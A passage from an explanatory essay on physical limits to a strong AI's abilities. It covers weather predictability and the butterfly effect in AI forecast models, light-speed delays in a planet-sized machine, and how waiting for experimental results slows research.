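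7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

If each halving also halved the boxes' height, ten halvings would require about a billion times as many boxes and bring the forecast to within ten minutes of the 14-day limit. Further halvings would add at most ten minutes in total (own calculation).

Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether it follows rigorously from the equations for fluids. *Butterfly effects*, in Physics Today, argues that an actual butterfly could not cause a tornado, because molecular friction would damp out so small a disturbance. But forecasters also miss larger disturbances, such as individual clouds.

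If the two-week limit is right, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by about ten days in the textbook case but only about five in the real atmosphere. Sotala is right that people need not be close to the limits of prediction, but for this kind of weather forecast, people with computers may already be well over halfway to the limit.

The limit applies to the weather on a particular day, and averages can still be predicted. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year, but January there will almost certainly be colder than July. A machine could also give reliable probabilities. Forecasters already estimate these by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and aid agencies use the results to send supplies before a disaster. Acting can also remove the need to predict, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm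 without a weather forecast.

### Do AI forecasts get round the limit?

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Their success is a reason to be cautious about supposed limits. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would need 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was based on searching the records for a close match to today's weather. Neural networks can instead learn general patterns, and even apply what they learn from one region to another.

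But these models have not clearly passed the two-week limit. Two of those that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested remained skilful for a little over nine days. AI models also have trouble reproducing the butterfly effect. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) found that none of the models it tested reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a fundamental limit, and others showed signs of one only because of numerical noise in the computer. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales over time, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

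Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They compared four versions of the Pangu-Weather model, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The one-hour version, trained on more frequent data, showed something like the butterfly effect but was skilful for only 2.0 days. In a much simpler artificial system, networks trained on complete data also behaved more realistically and made worse forecasts. The models seem to forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small processes without following each one.

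This makes estimates of the true limit from an AI model doubtful. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the AI model GraphCast to produce retrospective forecasts of 2020 weather that remained useful for 27.5 days. They started from the recorded weather and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce the difference between GraphCast's forecast and what actually happened. They point out that nobody can do this in real time, because it requires knowing the outcome.

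Vonich and Hakim take the result as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for at least that long at large scales. But tiny adjustments to the starting state of a chaotic model have large effects later, so someone who knows the outcome could also steer the model towards it from a starting state that isn't quite the true one. When Vonich and Hakim put their adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. This suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults.

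The adjustments also had to be very fine. 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, were precise enough to tune forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, but longer forecasts needed 64-bit numbers. No network of weather stations measures the atmosphere to seven digits. So even if suitable starting states exist, a strong AI would have no obvious way to find them in advance.

### How large can one mind be?

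Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, and no signal can travel faster. Light needs about 42 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter. A machine the size of the Earth that took one step per nanosecond would therefore complete about 42 million steps before a signal from one side reached the other.

If one nanosecond in the machine corresponds to the millisecond that a neuron needs between spikes, the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, and each delay is a million times longer in proportion (own calculations):

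| Distance | Time for light to cross | Nanosecond steps | Equivalent wait for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1 nanosecond | 1 | 1 millisecond |
| 30 m | 100 nanoseconds | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| Earth's diameter | 42 milliseconds | 42 million | 12 hours |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 billion | 15 days |
| Earth to Sun | 8.3 minutes | 500 billion | 16 years |

The two sides of the Earth-sized machine would be like two people who exchange letters and wait a day for each reply. Signals take roughly 1.5 to 150 milliseconds to cross a human brain, depending on the nerve fibre. For its delays to be no longer than a brain's relative to its speed of thought, the fast machine could be at most about 45 m across. But an Earth-sized machine that thought only at human speed would be about as closely connected as a brain, so a very large machine can still be unified if it thinks slowly enough.

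Whether the fast version is one agent or many depends on the decision. Suppose it has 100 units of fuel, and each side receives a request for all 100 at the same moment. If both sides agree immediately, they promise 200 units. Each side could instead wait 42 milliseconds to learn whether the other has a competing request, then follow a fixed rule about which request takes priority. Or the machine could give each side 50 units in advance, which would let both act immediately but prevent either from using all 100.

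If the two sides ran the same program with the same goals, each could often guess what the other would do. But they would see different things, and in 42 million steps each could learn a lot that the other didn't know. Before the telegraph, naval captains spent months out of contact with their governments and relied on standing orders, yet people still treated the captains' actions as those of a single state. Similarly, the machine could be one agent when it plans next year's construction and many when it has to respond within a millisecond.

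It is harder to say whether a strong AI would have one stream of experience, if it had any. Wolfram suggests that people make one decision at a time and have a single thread of conscious experience because they have one body. If he is right, a machine with many bodies might have many threads. But this is a conjecture, and nobody knows how to count the streams of experience in a machine.

Doubling a machine's width makes room for eight times as many parts but also doubles the time a signal takes to cross it. This makes a larger machine better for problems that split into separate cases, such as the 200 TB colouring proof, but worse for a chain of reasoning in which every step needs a result from the far side. A thousand such steps would take 42 seconds in the Earth-sized machine and a ten-thousandth of a second in one 30 m across. Engineers would probably keep closely connected reasoning in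 small units and send only conclusions between distant ones.

### Waiting for results

A machine that thinks faster still has to wait to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends, and it would have to wait for the results of many experiments too. Concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength, trees take decades to grow, and a study of what happens to patients after five years takes at least five years. Suppose people spend ten years on a project, eight thinking and two waiting for results. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in three days, but the project would still take two years. The whole project would go only about five times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on this.

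A capable machine could often shorten the two years of waiting, which this argument treats as fixed. It might need fewer experiments because it could get more out of existing data, and it could run experiments in parallel. If there are 1,000 possible recipes for a material and each takes a month to test, testing them one at a time takes about 83 years, while testing them all together takes a month. Testing them together requires 1,000 sets of equipment, which somebody has to build first. Running experiments in parallel also doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last, as when a plant breeder has to grow one generation before choosing the parents of the next.

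Larger trials can save time too. Suppose a medical trial has to record 100 heart attacks to show whether a drug works, and 1% of the patients have one each year. This takes ten years with 1,000 patients and about five weeks with 100,000. But the larger trial would show the drug's effects only over those first five weeks. Any harm that took five years to appear would still take five years to detect.

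Simulation could replace some of the waiting. Chen and colleagues note that AI weather models can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based ones. Engineers can test thousands of bridge designs on a computer before they build one, because they understand the forces involved. But a simulation only works out the consequences of what its designers assumed or what it learned from data, so it can't reveal a side effect that depends on some unknown fact about the body.

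A simulation can also be reliable for one purpose and misleading for another. A machine that used the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather would get good forecasts for the coming week, but wrong answers about how tiny errors grow. It could discover this only by checking the model's results against something else. For a simulation of a new drug or material, that check may be the experiment the simulation was meant to replace.

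Waiting would therefore slow a strong AI much more in some fields than in others. It would hardly matter in mathematics or programming, where a machine can check most of its work immediately, but it could be the biggest constraint in research on human ageing. A machine might propose a promising treatment in an afternoon and test it on cells and short-lived animals within a few years, but it would still take decades to find out whether people treated at 40 were healthier at 80.
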